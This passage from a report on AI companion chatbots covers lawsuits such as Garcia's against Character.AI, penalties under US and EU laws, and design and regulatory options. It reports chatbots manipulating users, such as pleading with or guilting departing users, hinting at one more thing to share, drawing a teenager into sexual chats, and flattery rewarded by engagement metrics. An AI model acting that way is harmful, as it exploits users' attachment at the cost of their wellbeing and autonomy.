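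### Lawsuits and penalties

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. She alleged that her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had become dependent on a Character.AI chatbot that drew him into romantic and sexual conversations, and that the app's design contributed to his suicide in February 2024.

The defendants argued that the US First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protected the chatbot's output. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the output was speech, although she allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive speech. She also allowed product liability claims over defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, rather than ideas its characters expressed.

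In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether her allegations were true, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling on speech. The case still showed other families and investors that a court might treat a companion app as a product with a faulty design.

In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in a coordinated action. They allege that its general assistant, ChatGPT, harmed children and deceived adults, in violation of state consumer protection laws. Such laws usually apply to any business that deceives its customers, so the states don't have to prove that ChatGPT is a companion.

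The statutes add penalties that vary widely in size. National Law Review's *New York Enacts Legislation Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and AI Companions* gives the figure for New York's first companion law.

| Law | Who can bring a case | Most they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law (2025) | Attorney general | $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 | Anyone a violation injures | Their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
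| California's SB 1119 | Public prosecutors | $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, $15,000 if intentional |
| California's SB 1119 | A harmed child, or a parent | Actual losses and legal fees |
| New York's S. 9051-B | Attorney general | $25,000 per violation, plus damages and profits |
| EU AI Act, manipulation | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
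| EU AI Act, disclosure | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

A tactic stops paying when the expected penalty exceeds the gain:

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > extra profit per user

In the toy example, where a company gains $10 per subscriber, a penalty of $5,000 per child outweighs the gain if the chance of having to pay it is above 1 in 500. With a $25,000 penalty, the chance only has to be above 1 in 2,500. The maximum daily penalty in New York's first law adds up to about $5.5 million a year, however many people use the app. That would be about a month's revenue for Character.AI at its peak, but very little for OpenAI or Google.

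New York's attorney general can also ask a court to order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. For a company that builds reward models from users' conversations, losing those models could hurt more than the fine, because its rivals would keep theirs.

Penalties deter only companies that have something to lose. A start-up with no assets can close and reopen under another name. New York's new law addresses part of this by making affiliated companies jointly liable if they arranged their structure to avoid responsibility. California, however, exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its safety audits until 2032. Character.AI's revenue peaked at about $64 million a year. Until then, the audits will cover the largest companies but miss most special-purpose apps, including many of those in the farewell audit that pleaded with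 departing users.

SB 1119 lets a harmed child or a parent sue over in-chat advertising that breaks its rules, but only prosecutors can enforce its limits on selling and sharing children's data. A child who sues over emotional harm must show serious emotional distress.

### Designs that would not depend on attachment

Without waiting for a law, companies could let users choose how social a chatbot is. The same advice about sleep could come in a plain style, a friendly style, or a style in which the chatbot claims to get nervous at night too. The many people who want warmth could still choose it, but few users change a default, so most of the effect would come from the default the company picks. A cooler default need not make a chatbot less useful, since people in the British trial by Kirk and colleagues found the warm versions no more helpful than the cold ones.

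An even simpler design is a neutral farewell, in which the chatbot answers a goodbye with a goodbye and asks nothing. Companies would lose little by giving up guilt, which prolongs the chat by seconds and drives users away. They would lose more by giving up hints that the chatbot has one more thing to share. Outsiders can easily check this design, and a regulator could repeat the farewell audit every month.

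The hardest change is to select for something other than time spent. In the example of the invented user who types "I should go to bed", the company could also ask a sample of users the next morning whether they were glad of the conversation.

| Draft reply | Chance that she writes back | Chance that she is glad next morning |
|---|---|---|
| "Good night! Sleep well." | 10% | 80% |
| "Already? I was just about to tell you something." | 40% | 55% |

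With the same software, a reward model trained on the first measure picks the second reply, and one trained on the second measure picks the reply that lets her sleep.

But wellbeing measures can also mislead. Few people answer surveys, and those who do may be the fondest of the product. Flattery would also score well, because people like it and may not notice how it affects their judgement. A better test would follow randomly chosen groups for months and ask about loneliness, sleep and time with other people. Large companies already run A/B tests, so they would mostly need to add these questions and run the tests for longer, not build new technology. They would also have to be willing to reject a version that makes more money.

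Competition limits how much a company will restrain its own products, because rivals that keep their users can spend more on winning new ones. A legal minimum reduces that advantage. The lawyer Kandi Parsons says that companies generally prefer all their competitors to be "operating under the same set of requirements" (Hutchinson, *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law*, 2026). Lecher reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) that OpenAI supported SB 1119, and this preference may help explain why. A company that sells AI for coding and office work also has less to lose from such a law than one that sells only companionship.

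### Objections to regulation

The main legal threat to the American laws is a free speech challenge. US courts are generally hostile to rules about content, and a statute that lists the sentiments a chatbot may not express to a teenager looks like one. Parsons expects groups to challenge stricter laws that come close to First Amendment rights. Judge Conway's ruling helps states somewhat, but it was one trial judge's preliminary view in a case that then settled. Rules about memory, notifications, data sales and age checks seem easier to defend than a ban on "emotional appeals", because they regulate what the product does with users and their information. They also do the most to change how much companies gain from users' attachment. A court might still see a daily limit on conversation as a limit on speech.

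Age checks raise unusually serious privacy concerns for these products. An adult who tells a companion about an affair or a suicidal thought may not want the company to have her passport too, and Character.AI's users have already learned that their conversations can be passed to another party. New York's law requires operators to delete the information immediately after the check, with exceptions for legal compliance. They must also offer at least one method that doesn't need government identification or that keeps the user anonymous to them. In California, an operator can avoid checking ages by treating everyone as a child. That protects privacy, but an adult who declines to prove her age would then face the two-hour limit and lose her companion's memory.

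Companies also complain that laws differ from state to state, as the rules on chatbot memory do. In California, a 15-year-old with a parent's permission can use a companion chatbot that remembers last week's conversations. In New York, the same chatbot may not use anything personal she said in an earlier session, even if her parents consent. The two laws also cover different products. California's applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, while New York's applies to almost any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, except tools limited to tasks such as customer service. These differences burden small firms most, because lawyers and separate versions cost about as much for 10,000 users as for ten million.

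A single federal law would solve this, but Congress has done little, and President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. Until Congress passes one, a firm can apply the strictest state rule everywhere. Overlap between state rules also reduces some of the burden. Eichen and Leong note that Colorado's draft regulations would accept largely the same age checks as California's.

The most serious objection to such rules is that they can take away something people value. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, The Business Council opposed an earlier version of New York's bill because it would in effect shut minors out of educational and general-purpose tools. Newsom made a similar point in 2025 when he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's chatbots that he feared would amount to a ban. If a company finds it cheaper to exclude teenagers than to redesign its product, an isolated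 16-year-old may lose a chatbot that was helping her. The evidence doesn't show how many such teenagers there are. California's approach carries less of this risk than New York's because it allows companion chatbots without the features that do most to keep people using them.

China's rules permit companions for adults, but ByteDance and Alibaba were cautious and withdrew user-created companions from their assistants, Doubao and Qwen, before the rules took effect, as Stanciuc reports in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). Companions were one feature among many for both companies, and removing them was simpler than policing them. Replika's users grieved when the company removed part of their companions' character, and losing the whole companion is presumably worse. Lawmakers could require a few months' notice and a way to export the conversations. The export option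 would also make it easier for users to leave a companion that is still available.
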